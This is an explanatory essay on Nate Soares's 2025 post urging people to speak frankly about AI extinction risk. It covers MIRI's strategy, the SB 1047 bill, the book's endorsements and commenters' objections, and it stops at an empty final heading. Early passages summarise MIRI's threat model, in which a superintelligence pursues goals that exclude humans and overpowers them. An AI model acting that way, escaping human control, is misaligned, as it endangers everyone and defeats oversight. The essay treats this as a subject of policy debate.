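# Nate Soares's "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger"

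## Nate Soares, his book and the occasion for the post

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* is a short essay that Nate Soares published in June 2025. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The essay urges people who privately believe that advanced AI could kill everyone to say so, especially those who work on AI policy in Washington. In his experience, many of them instead bring politicians a milder worry that seems more acceptable, such as terrorists using AI to make bioweapons. Soares thinks this is a bad mistake, because the milder worry takes attention away from the real one and listeners can often tell that the speaker is holding something back.

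Soares uses "courage" narrowly, to mean saying plainly what you think the real problem is. A person can do that politely and while admitting uncertainty. Much of the pushback came from people who share his fear of AI but disagree with him about how to talk about it.

### Soares and MIRI

Soares studied computer science and economics at George Washington University, according to Wikipedia's article *Nate Soares*, and built software as a contractor for the US Department of Defense before joining Microsoft and then Google. He joined MIRI in April 2014. ITIF, a Washington think tank, named him as the main author of most of MIRI's technical agenda in its speaker biography, *Nate Soares*. He later became MIRI's chief executive, then its president when its strategy changed, as Harlan Stewart of its communications team reported.

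That change was one of several at MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that a smarter mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call the alignment problem, which is how to get a powerful AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the main research push of the previous few years had "largely failed." By 2023, as MIRI (2024) explained in a strategy update, its leaders had lost most of their hope that anyone would solve the problem in time and had gained a little hope in governments. They put policy and public communication ahead of research. Lisa Thiergart, who managed the research program, dissented in a footnote because she thought technical arguments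 aimed at regulators and lab decision makers would do more good than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

Soares and Yudkowsky expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly every mental task, to kill everyone. They argue that nobody can reliably tell what a modern AI is aiming at, because engineers don't write its behavior line by line but train it, adjusting enormous numbers of internal values until the outputs score well. Yudkowsky, writing in TIME in 2023, called those values "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers." In their view, a system that can solve hard problems over long stretches of time must in effect pursue goals; *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction for newcomers, treats the two abilities as essentially the same thing. If nobody knows how to make the system care about people, its goals will probably leave them out. Even without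 hating anyone, it could use the matter humans are made of for something else, and humans would lose a contest with a far more capable mind. There would be no second try, because everyone would be dead. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction upward of 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. Plenty of researchers who take the danger seriously give much lower figures, and others reject the argument, so people who follow the advice to "say what you believe" would say different things about the danger.

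### The Overton window

Most of the dispute is about the Overton window, the range of views that people can voice in public life without others dismissing them as extreme. This range changes over time. In 1960, an American politician would have seemed extreme for wanting to ban smoking in every bar and restaurant, whereas today one would seem extreme for proposing to allow it again.

An advocate whose real view lies outside the Overton window can ask for something smaller that already sounds reasonable, or state the real view and hope that repetition makes it sound less strange. The choice is harder because no one can see where the window is. People guess at its edges from what others dare to say, so when everyone guesses too cautiously, everyone stays quiet, and the silence seems to confirm their guesses.

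### Speaking openly before 2025

Extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans, became a much more common topic in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and its stronger model GPT-4 followed in March. That month an open letter asked AI labs to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky declined to sign and wrote in a March 29 article for TIME that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with governments tracking the specialized chips and prepared, as a last resort, to bomb a data center that broke the ban.

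Yudkowsky also complained that many researchers thought they were heading for a catastrophe, but more of them dared to say so in private than in public. Friends had been telling him that when outsiders first heard about the danger from AI, they tended to answer that maybe nobody should build it. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. His complaint anticipates Soares's later argument that insiders were being careful for the sake of an audience that did not need it.

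The reception gave both camps something to point to. MIRI reported that the article was TIME's most visited page for a week and that the public response had been better than the institute expected. It also brought the kind of trouble that makes advisers counsel caution. Within two days Yudkowsky was adding notes to an online copy to deny that he had proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign a treaty. (He had written that allied governments should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange in order to stop dangerous training runs. That is a different proposal, though still not one that a press officer would have let through.)

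Warnings about AI danger gained respectable support on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of the leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed, as did a former president of Estonia, but Meta's leaders did not.

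The sentence is much milder than Yudkowsky's article. Signatories did not have to name a probability or back a policy, which helps to explain how the heads of companies competing to build the technology could sign it. But it made raising the subject safer for anyone who wanted to. Later that year Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a Senate forum on AI where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking those present for their "p(doom)," insiders' shorthand for an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted that at the start of the year.

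Once AI danger could be discussed openly, critics began complaining about people who still kept quiet about it. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabe (who gave only a first name) described an argument they kept hearing from AI safety people, investors and politicians. According to this argument, stopping progress toward human-level AI would be best but is infeasible, so one should push for what is feasible. Since extreme-sounding beliefs damage credibility, one should also keep them private, while never telling an outright lie. Leahy and Gabe called this lying because it predictably leaves listeners believing something false. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a set of safety conditions under which a company continues building more powerful models. They wrote that safety people praised such policies loudly but were much quieter about thinking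 that a saner world would stop. When Leahy and Gabe then argued for stopping, they were told that most of the safety community disagreed with them.

One of the sharp replies pointed out a weakness in any accusation of this kind. The commenter roughly estimated a 35% chance of doom overall, 25% if the US president ordered a pause on scaling in 2024, and 5% if the country instead set up a good regulator that enforced something like those company policies. Someone with these estimates who campaigns for a regulator isn't hiding a wish for a pause, but outsiders can't distinguish them from someone who is.

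Another commenter, who had talked with a number of people in AI policy while helping to evaluate a grant, thought the charge partly fair. The commenter said that people who argued from the risk of bioweapons did believe in it, but that many of them probably worried more about AI taking over and left that out because it would hurt their standing. They also pressed newcomers to be careful, fearing that a clumsy amateur would spoil an idea for whoever brought it to Congress next. The commenter had heard second-hand of one person in Washington who lost credibility by admitting to serious worry about superintelligence. This is a single anecdote, but it describes the loss of credibility that cautious people fear, and the commenter conceded that those people knew Washington far better.

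Leahy and Gabe thought hedging was bad strategy, but their argument was fundamentally moral. They held that people should be honest in public even if honesty seemed to raise the chance of disaster. Soares argues instead that frankness gets better results, a claim that evidence can count against.

### How the book came about

MIRI adopted frankness as a policy well before Soares wrote his post. The communications strategy that MIRI (2024) published on May 29 of that year aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Gretta Duleba, the communications manager, reported that several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, to stay well within the Overton window and not to lose credibility by being weird. She rejected the advice. Other organizations were already taking the diplomatic approach, she wrote, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI.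 She also thought that audiences know when someone is manipulating them. Her most important reason was that MIRI was asking for so much. A legislator might pass a reporting rule for many reasons, but would shut down an industry only after coming to believe that the alternative was death. MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, and Duleba accepted that it might lose some opportunities in the meantime.

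The strategy included plans for a short book for general readers, and by then work had begun. Soares describes the book's origins in the post and its comments. He started meeting "various staffers" in the summer of 2023, and their reception was a large part of why he began pressing Yudkowsky to write a book with him. In the post he also mentions private meetings with elected officials in Washington, where he noticed that the message was getting through. Soares and Yudkowsky started writing in early 2024, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on September 16, 2025. The title states the book's thesis, and "it" means superintelligence built by anything like present methods.

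Nobody outside those meetings can check how they went, and it is easy for a staffer to be gracious to a visitor. But the order of events gives Soares's account some support. He had concluded that blunt talk worked before there was a book to sell, and his institute had based its public strategy on the same idea a year before the post.

### The post and its two purposes

Soares published the essay on MIRI's site on June 26, 2025, about twelve weeks before the book came out. He also posted it on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing and where many readers already worry about AI. Other posts there were linking to it by July 1. A moderator later curated it, which is how the site's staff select writing for a wider readership. The moderator welcomed the encouragement to speak up, having been too cautious in the past, but found the argument "only moderately convincing."

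Toward the end of the essay, "at the risk of pandering," Soares asks readers to help the book get noticed. He explains that pre-orders can put it on the best-seller lists when it appears, which would help it get national attention. It had already reached some of Amazon's category lists the month before. If supporters kept up that pace for two and a half months and added a burst at the launch, he thought there was a real chance that politicians, journalists and the reader's neighbor would be taking the danger of extinction seriously by the end of the year.

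Soares therefore had an interest in his own conclusion. His main evidence that people are ready for blunt talk is the book's endorsements, the praise that public figures gave it before publication. Publishers collect endorsements to sell books, and anyone who takes these as a sign of a historic opening has a reason to order a copy. That is a reason to ask whom he approached and who said no, though not to dismiss the evidence, and Soares partly answers the question himself.

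Soares told commenters on LessWrong that a version of the essay had been in his drafts folder for years, and that he was releasing it now partly because he was trying to post more before the book came out. His other reason was that people had started telling him the endorsements did not fit their picture of the Overton window. One of them was a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and had drawn the opposite lesson from its defeat.

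## Soares's argument and the evidence he offered

A veto that the two friends could read in opposite ways was not much to go on, so the essay had to offer something better. It offers an argument about how people talk to politicians, a story about a dinner, and the reception of an unpublished book. The argument is clearest in the comments under MIRI's essay on LessWrong, where Soares broke it into numbered claims during an exchange with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. (Shlegeris replied that the essay itself had not made clear which of these claims it was defending, or which parts were evidence for which.)

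### The argument

Soares first discusses the habit of raising a substitute concern, such as AI-aided bioweapons, instead of the fear that actually motivates the speaker. He gives several reasons for thinking this habit is a grave mistake.

First, the substitute worry often isn't more acceptable than the real one, which plenty of people are willing to hear about. The speaker then gains nothing by substituting, and the main loss is attention to the real worry. A legislator may spend a meeting on bioweapons instead of superintelligence, and then reasonably look for a remedy for bioweapons.

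Campaigning on a substitute issue can also turn allies into opponents, because someone who agrees that superintelligence is very dangerous might still dislike a rule aimed at a lesser harm. Finally, Soares thinks listeners notice when a visitor's stated worry doesn't explain how intense the visitor is. He expects substitutes to become a bigger problem over time, because an advocate who talks only about bioweapons this year will have trouble saying next year that everyone is on track to die.

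Soares suspects that so many intelligent people make this mistake because they confuse their own discomfort at saying something so far from what everyone else says with a prediction that it would go over badly, which they may never have checked. He also argues that a half-hearted check doesn't count. People are good at reading social cues, so an advocate who is visibly embarrassed to bring up extinction teaches the listener to find it embarrassing.

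That last point is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Soares could say that the person in Washington who reportedly lost credibility by being frank must have sounded ashamed. A defender can explain away any bad reception this way unless someone decides in advance what a confident delivery looks like.

Some people in Washington care a great deal about bioweapons. Soares asks whether they would still put bioweapons first if the whole world already agreed that the race to superintelligence was suicidal. He bets that most would not, and that they chose their subject by guessing what others would accept. This is a good question for an advocate to ask in private, but his claim about other people's motives is still a bet. He doesn't object to anyone who can honestly answer yes.

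### What counts as courage

Soares uses "courage" in a narrow sense that concerns what someone says, not their tone. He gives an example of saying it politely to a senator. The speaker grants that the senator needn't agree, states the belief, offers to explain the reasons whenever the senator likes, and suggests working together in the meantime where their interests overlap. His test is whether the speaker has conveyed the core of the situation and how dire they think it is. The goal is not to frighten the listener as much as possible.

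Readers had trouble with the idea, so Soares supplied sample sentences. One he approves of is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." It states how large the speaker thinks the danger is, and "on my model" marks the view as the speaker's own. In another, an imagined AI developer says that nobody should be allowed to race toward superintelligence, but that they are trying to build it anyway, expecting to do it better than the next person. Soares finds the developer's conduct perhaps a bit cowardly, but he accepts the statement, provided it's true of the person making it, because the developer hides nothing about what they think the world should do.

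One of the sentences Soares rejects is that everyone can agree "it'd be bad if AIs were used to enable terrorists to make bioweapons." He doesn't dispute the claim, but he objects to its use by speakers whose pressing fear is superintelligence, because it directs listeners to a different concern. He also rejects the argument that even a very small chance of disaster deserves attention because the consequences would be so huge. Someone who makes this argument while believing the danger is substantial is misreporting their own estimate to sound moderate.

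Whether a statement passes Soares's test for courage depends on who is speaking. A biosecurity specialist could say the bioweapons sentence courageously, so outsiders have the same trouble applying this test as they had with Leahy and Gabe's charge of lying. The test is therefore more useful for examining your own conduct than for accusing other people, though Soares uses it for both.

Soares applies this standard strictly. Shlegeris thought people who had worked on SB 1047 would happily say that it's ridiculous for AI companies to face no constraints that might help mitigate extreme risks. Soares found even this statement somewhat cowardly. He wrote that "risks" is a word for remote possibilities, and that nobody in a car heading for a cliff proposes a discussion of "gravity risks." The wording also lets a speaker treat the danger as tiny on one occasion and large on another.

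### The dinner

Soares's best story is about a dinner in late 2024 with an elected official, whom he doesn't name. He urged the other guests to say what they really thought, and the boldest thing anyone said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official answered, "My worries are much bigger than that," and described AI that improves itself, becomes superintelligent and wipes out humanity, a process the official said could begin within three years.

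This is good evidence that the guests had badly underestimated how much the official could bear to hear, even with Soares prodding them. They told him afterwards that they were surprised, and he reports that they have been franker in later meetings, which seems to him to have had good effects.

The anecdotes are weaker evidence about politicians. Soares says he had started collecting them, and people who collect anecdotes tend to keep the ones that fit their view. An official who comes to dinner with people worried about AI is also probably more interested in the subject than most. Soares himself reports that some of his acquaintances suggest such officials are just telling supporters what they want to hear. He adds that he isn't free to share all the details of these dinners, so an outsider can't do much to check whether those acquaintances are right.

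The story also doesn't test whether frankness persuades people, because the official arrived already afraid and nobody's frankness had changed their mind. Shlegeris made the related point that the anecdote shows which beliefs go over well but little about how to express them. The story does support the claim that a substitute for one's real concern can be no more welcome than the concern itself, and can waste an opportunity to raise it.

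### The endorsements

The endorsements are better evidence in one respect, because anyone can read them. In the essay as MIRI published it, Soares also explains how he and Yudkowsky sought them, including where they failed. They sent cold emails to famous people such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and few replied. A number of media personalities said they don't really endorse books, but many of them invited the two men onto their shows instead. Most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some of the officials praised the book privately.

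National security professionals responded very differently. Soares thinks he and Yudkowsky approached only seven, of whom five gave strong praise. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, gave a qualified statement. The seventh said they had no time, which Soares says may have been a polite refusal.

Most of the people the pair could reach through a remote personal connection also offered a solid endorsement. This group included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, the geneticist George Church, and the actor and writer Stephen Fry. Soares couldn't remember any of these long shots failing, but he supposed a few had, since the table meant to track every attempt "quickly devolved into chaos."

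The LessWrong moderator who curated the essay was not much persuaded by this evidence. The moderator wrote that the argument relied heavily on how Soares and Yudkowsky had sampled the praise, and that they had probably put a lot of effort into getting strong snippets rather than representative ones. Elsewhere in the comments, Soares answered this sort of objection by saying that the endorsements would have surprised him "even if they had been maximally cherry-picked," because you usually can't find endorsements like those.

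Both have a point because they are asking different questions. Selected praise is nearly useless for predicting how a typical economist or general would react to the book. But a handful of cases is enough to show that some prominent people outside the field will put their names to a book with this title, however hard the authors had to look for them. Anyone who thought the subject was still professionally embarrassing for a former Fed chair should change their mind on seeing Bernanke's name.

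The seven national security professionals come closest to a proper sample, since Soares gives the number he approached as well as the number who said yes. But seven is so few that, even if he had drawn them at random from the whole profession, five out of seven would be compatible with a true rate of strong praise anywhere from about 29% to 96%. He also didn't draw them at random, and people choose whom to ask for an endorsement partly by guessing who will give one.

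There is a bigger gap between endorsers and the legislators whom the advice mostly concerns. An endorser could read the whole book at leisure, while a member of Congress may get a few minutes of conversation. An endorser can also recommend a book as important without accepting its conclusion or the policy that follows from it. Unlike a retired general, elected officials face voters and donors, and they mostly stayed silent. Soares complains that none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would yet do so in public. That fits his belief that officials are more worried than they let on, but it fits equally well with the cautious adviser's belief that saying so in public still does a politician some harm. Endorsements are almost no evidence of what ordinary voters think, and a poll would be better.

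The evidence also lacks a comparison, because nobody showed the same seven people a milder book about AI, one that focused on bioweapons and did not warn of extinction. That book might have won seven endorsements or two. The praise therefore shows that eminent people can respond warmly to a blunt message, which many advisers had doubted, but it doesn't show whether bluntness worked better than tact would have.

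### What SB 1047 required

The argument with the friend was about a real bill, SB 1047. Soares advised its authors, as they drafted it, to be much more explicit that AI threatens human extinction and to include regulations strong enough to prevent that. They didn't take the advice. By his account, the first drafts had "the faintest of teeth," the legislature soon removed those, and what remained more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports.

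This understates the bill's requirements. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as both houses passed it in August 2024, applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a detailed safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill also banned the developer from releasing the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

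Developers also had to get an outside audit and submit a signed statement to the state's attorney general every year. They had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and could not retaliate against whistleblowers. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a new model just over the cost threshold, those maximums are about $10 million and $30 million.

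Soares is more accurate in saying that legislators weakened the bill. The March version would have established a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The final text had a nine-member board that would mainly approve regulations, including updates to which models the law covered. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) explained that the August amendments removed all criminal violations and limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. A court could still order a developer to fix a dangerous flaw before that point.

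Soares is right about the bill's wording, which was his main complaint. The opening findings name biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons and refer to "the most severe risks," but they don't mention extinction. The idea that an AI might escape human control does appear deep in the definitions, where one kind of critical harm involves a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Almost anyone who didn't already fear superintelligence would miss the worry and take this for a liability clause.

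### Two readings of the veto

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it at the end of September. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models could prove as dangerous. Supporters found this objection hard to believe because they had left small models out of the bill to reassure its opponents.

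Soares's friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, and that weakening it a little more might have got it signed. If so, the advice to be blunter would be completely wrong. Soares looked instead at what national politicians were saying about AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz warned that it would put the United States behind China. J.D. Vance, then a senator, feared that it would "entrench the tech incumbents" and shut out new companies. Soares concluded that politicians took the bill for an ordinary attempt by big companies to capture their regulator. He thought the mistake was natural, because people who really believed that everyone was going to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports.

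The public record only partly supports Soares's account. The official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-732*, shows that Vance was speaking on July 11, 2024 at a federal hearing about AI and privacy, before California had passed anything. His example of a real danger from AI was predators using more believable chatbots to reach children, which fits Soares's account because Vance doesn't seem to have had extinction in mind. But Vance went on to say that CEOs of large technology companies often came to talk about "the terrible safety dangers of this new technology" and urge Congress to regulate quickly. He had heard alarming warnings about AI, and they had made him suspicious of the people giving them.

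Cruz is a harder case for Soares, because he understood that some people were warning of extinction but thought they were making it up for commercial advantage. In his opening statement that same day, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*, he attacked federal proposals for relying on "hysterical, doomsday prophecies." Later that month, as the committee voted on a batch of federal bills, he dismissed existential dangers as "all theoretical" in its *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He also mocked the idea that a new bureaucracy would prevent "the entire annihilation of the human race," and concluded that the real issue was regulatory capture.

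Cruz's charge had some basis. OpenAI had endorsed several of the bills before the committee that day and Google was backing others, as FedScoop's *Senate Commerce Committee advances several bills on AI* reported. Soares could fairly say that this proves his point about fishiness, since a company that warns of annihilation and then supports a research program invites Cruz's response. The charge fits SB 1047 badly, though, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. But Soares's diagnosis was that politicians hadn't grasped what the people who wrote the bill feared. Cruz had heard that fear stated and laughed at it, so stating it in the first line of a California bill might only have prompted more ridicule from him.

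### Why the veto couldn't settle it

Soares concedes that the veto didn't favor his view or his friend's, since each of them could fit it into what they already believed. In an invented example, the friend is 80% confident that bills like this fail by sounding too alarming, and 20% confident in Soares's theory that they fail by sounding too tame. A veto was 70% likely under either theory. After the veto, the friend's confidence in the first theory should be 0.8 × 0.7 divided by (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7), which is still 80%. Soares, starting from the opposite numbers, should also remain 80% confident in his own theory. The veto would have been a reason for them to change their confidence only if it had been more likely under one theory than the other.

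That is why the endorsements interested both Soares and his friend. Suppose the invented friend is again 80% confident that blunt talk repels people, and that strong praise from five of seven national security professionals was 10% likely if it does and 40% likely if it doesn't. The same calculation gives 0.08 divided by 0.16, so the friend's confidence drops to 50%. The real friend, whom Soares had been consulting about which names would impress Washington, shifted less, saying only that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of the Overton window.

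Soares gives two more cases that he and some of his friends interpreted in opposite ways. In January 2025 Cruz had Elon Musk on his podcast and asked, rather dismissively, how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity. Some months later an interviewer asked Vance, by then vice president, whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that includes human extinction, answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends thought Cruz was scoffing at the danger and Vance was set on racing. Soares was encouraged that both were at least engaging with the real issue. By that generous standard, Cruz's mockery in July 2024 should also have encouraged him.

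### Would a blunter bill have done better?

Shlegeris thought that a more restrictive SB 1047 would have been less likely to become law, because opponents would have found it easier to attack and fewer people would have agreed that it was a step in the right direction. He asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger. He thought it surely would not have been the AI companies and venture capitalists who had lobbied against it and had probably persuaded Newsom.

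Soares didn't name anyone. He answered that he had wanted a different bill, and had never proposed the same one with a few more restrictions. His bill would openly state that it addressed a looming danger described by scientists and industry leaders, and its provisions would fit that danger. He remembered telling the drafters that this would probably make the bill less likely to pass, but better for the public conversation and far more useful if it did pass. He added that he might be remembering this in a way that flattered him.

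This concedes a good deal to the friend. Soares himself recalls that tact had the better odds of getting a law passed in 2024. His case rests on the effect on public debate, where he thinks the real bill did no good at best and serious harm at worst. He suspects it helped turn Cruz and Vance against AI regulation and hardened the opposition of Newsom and Nancy Pelosi. He also thinks it led people to see the danger as something annual reports could handle. The claim about Cruz and Vance is weak, since their speeches in July 2024 were about federal proposals. The claim about annual reports is more plausible, but nobody measured the effect.

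Shlegeris thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover if it had become law, even though it fell well short of what was needed. Another commenter agreed with Soares that the bill should have been stronger and clearer or not gone ahead at all, but also agreed with Shlegeris that a stronger, clearer bill was politically impossible. The commenter therefore thought that having no bill would have been better than what happened.

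In a footnote, Soares included the friend's further reservation that frankness working in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023. A commenter who welcomed the essay had reason to agree. While working on a report written mostly in 2023, the commenter had met fierce resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction," and even "AGI," the common abbreviation for human-level AI.

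## Objections about certainty, audience and blame

Hardly anyone who replied to Soares defended hiding their beliefs. Some of the most useful comments under the essay on LessWrong came from people who accepted much of his advice but couldn't work out from it what to say. Some were less sure of disaster than he is, and others had in mind listeners who had never thought about AI danger.

### Speaking plainly about a milder view

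One commenter disagreed with Soares on many topics but strongly agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed of their worries. This commenter didn't believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. A person can be just as unashamed in saying that AI poses a real threat to humanity's survival and that society should do more about it. The commenter advised people to find a position they can stand behind and talk about it as if it were sensible. Soares has little reason to object, because someone who recites the book's title without believing it misreports their view as much as someone who talks about bioweapons instead of their real worry.

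Another commenter worried that a milder message would backfire, because people are warned about remote but terrible possibilities so often that they have learned to tune the warnings out. The commenter had read many online remarks by critics of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. These critics often assumed that the movement's concern about AI rested on a tiny chance of a huge loss, and they thought the argument was a trick.

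Soares agreed that such arguments do damage, but claimed almost nobody who has studied the issue thinks the chance is really small. Other commenters corrected him. One recalled that Quintin Pope, a well-known critic of Yudkowsky's arguments, had put the chance at around 1%. Soares replied that he had written "most anyone" to allow for exceptions.

Soares also explained that a low estimate of the risk can conceal an alarming belief. Some people think disaster is unlikely only because they expect humanity to change course. One person may put the risk at 10% because they think the technology is probably safe, while another gives the same figure because they think it is deadly but that somebody will stop it. Soares wants people who hold the second view to say plainly that humanity is currently heading for disaster.

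The first commenter also wasn't convinced that people should always raise the subject, and Soares didn't respond to that point. His essay urges people to raise it "loudly and often." Someone could accept everything he says about tone, including the advice to speak without shame, and still think that a particular meeting is the wrong place to bring up extinction.

### Treating a contested claim as obvious

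Shlegeris also agreed that shame doesn't help. He thought confident speakers show that any response is fine with them, which puts listeners at ease and frees them to give their true objections. But he was bothered by the essay's advice to share concerns "as if they're obvious and sensible." A listener who doesn't find the claim obvious may wonder whether the speaker takes them for an idiot, or is an ideologue who has no idea how few people agree. Treating the claim as obvious also makes it awkward for the listener to say "actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?"

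He would speak differently to people who already disagree, people who have never thought about the question, and people who have heard of it but feel unsure. In his own conversations, he tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff." He once made the mistake of treating strange beliefs as obvious in a talk, and a blogger criticized him for it. He had been hoping for pushback but hadn't made that clear.

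Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they don't. He had meant to make two other points. One was about insiders who spend their time arguing over whether the chance of doom is 25% or more than 90%. When an elected official asks how bad things look, they answer in terms of that dispute and convey little except uncertainty. Soares wants them to start instead with what many of them are quite sure of, which is that companies are recklessly trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they're doing.

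He also argued that people in Washington concede too much by treating the views of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses the danger, as the scientific consensus. As a result, he said, they present themselves as a fringe when they aren't one.

Shlegeris doubted that the arguments over percentages had much effect, since he knew of nobody who lost their nerve in front of officials because of them. Another commenter guessed that people stress their uncertainty because they fear their real position is unpalatable. If so, people cite percentages mostly to hide embarrassment, which is closer to Soares's original argument.

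Soares later changed the sentence that Shlegeris had objected to. He now recommends sharing concerns "while remembering how straightforward and sensible and widely supported the key elements are." This is an improvement because it describes what speakers should keep in mind, no longer tells them to treat listeners as if they already agreed, and covers only the "key elements" of the case. But two sentences later, Soares still says that people are more likely to take the threat seriously if you act as if it's obvious, so Shlegeris's complaint still applies to that line.

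The phrase "widely supported" also drew objections. Soares suggests asking a dismissive listener what they think they know that Nobel laureates, lab heads and the most cited researchers don't. One commenter answered that some experts are worried and others aren't, and that people can spot cherry-picking. Another thought it looks suspicious to offer famous names when someone has asked for reasons, especially to policymakers, who constantly hear contradictory claims about AI. A defender pointed out that almost no respected doctors worry about witches' curses, so a substantial number of worried experts should count as evidence.

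Broad support is a reason to hear the argument, but the speaker still has to make it. The support is also for a mild claim. A commenter cited a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, and 12% disagreed. People can agree with that without accepting the book's thesis or wanting to shut anything down.

### Whether a 25% estimate supports "stop"

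Soares thought that people on both sides of the argument over the odds of an AI catastrophe could confidently tell an official that "this is ridiculous and should stop." One commenter replied that someone who puts the odds near 25% can't honestly say this without saying what kind of stop they want, because a movement to stop AI might make things much worse.

The commenter drew a loose analogy with the leftists in Iran who confidently argued that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and should stop. They were right in a sense, but the 1979 revolution brought Ayatollah Khomeini to power, and his government jailed and executed many leftists. So much depended on how the regime ended that "it should stop" was poor guidance, even for people who had good reason to hate the regime.

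An invented example shows why the starting estimate matters. Suppose a campaign has an even chance of producing a sound treaty or a botched one. Someone who starts at 25% might expect a sound treaty to cut the risk to 10% and a botched one to raise it to 50%. The average is 30%, so by their own estimate the campaign does harm. Someone who starts at 90% might expect a sound treaty to cut the risk to 40%, and a botched one couldn't raise it above 100%. Their average is at most 70%, so they should campaign.

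Another commenter granted that the question was complicated but made much the same complaint as Leahy and Gabe. The commenter said that people who privately wish the race would stop, and fear only that it might be stopped in a harmful way, tell outsiders that stopping is naive. They leave out the wish, which the commenter thought was the most important part.

The commenter who had brought up Iran agreed, admitted to sometimes doing this, and was now trying to say more consistently "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this." They still disliked calling the situation unacceptable by normal standards of risk management. They wrote that no normal standard exists for the future of humanity, just as none existed for Britain or the United States when they were deciding whether to enter the Second World War.

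This exchange settles much of the disagreement. A person can pass Soares's test by saying that they wish nobody were building superintelligence and that they don't trust any current plan for preventing it, because they are being open about both their fear and their doubt. But this gives little help to a senator who asks what to do next.

*Why we should talk specifically amid uncertainty*, a January 2026 essay that links to Soares's post, applies the word "courage" to that next step. It draws on a talk at an effective altruism conference in New York, where a longtime Defense Department staffer said that policymaking is more like engineering than science and that his listeners should back specific policies despite their flaws. People avoid this because whoever backs an imperfect policy attracts the criticism, so they add qualifications until there is no proposal left to vote on. But the essay's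 own proposal is a version of the Green New Deal that would expand the electricity supply alongside data centers. A legislator could vote for that without learning that anyone feared extinction, so being specific, though it takes some nerve, doesn't ensure that anyone mentions the real worry.

*You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, another essay from 2026, supports Soares's advice for a different reason. Allies, opponents and journalists react to a message and then to one another, so nobody can forecast how a carefully weakened claim will shift opinion years later, and people might as well say what they think. The essay concedes that those who worried about AI were sharply split over how much to worry, and that the split was unclear even to insiders, so some of what sounded like evasion must have been real disagreement.

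The main cautionary example is "Defund the Police." Activists adopted the slogan in 2020 because they thought an extreme demand would make moderate reforms look reasonable. Republicans attributed it to every Democrat, and polls found it unpopular even among Black voters who strongly supported the underlying policies. A reader replied that some activists may have sincerely meant it. Even if they did, their opponents still decided what the slogan meant, and people who call for AI to "stop" run the same risk.

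The essay's argument is also a problem for Soares. If nobody can predict how speech changes public opinion, nobody can be confident in his claim that frankness will get better results. The essay recommends frankness partly because it at least shows you who disagrees and why. It also says that legislative negotiation may work differently, and legislators are the people Soares most wants to reach.

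### Starting with present harms

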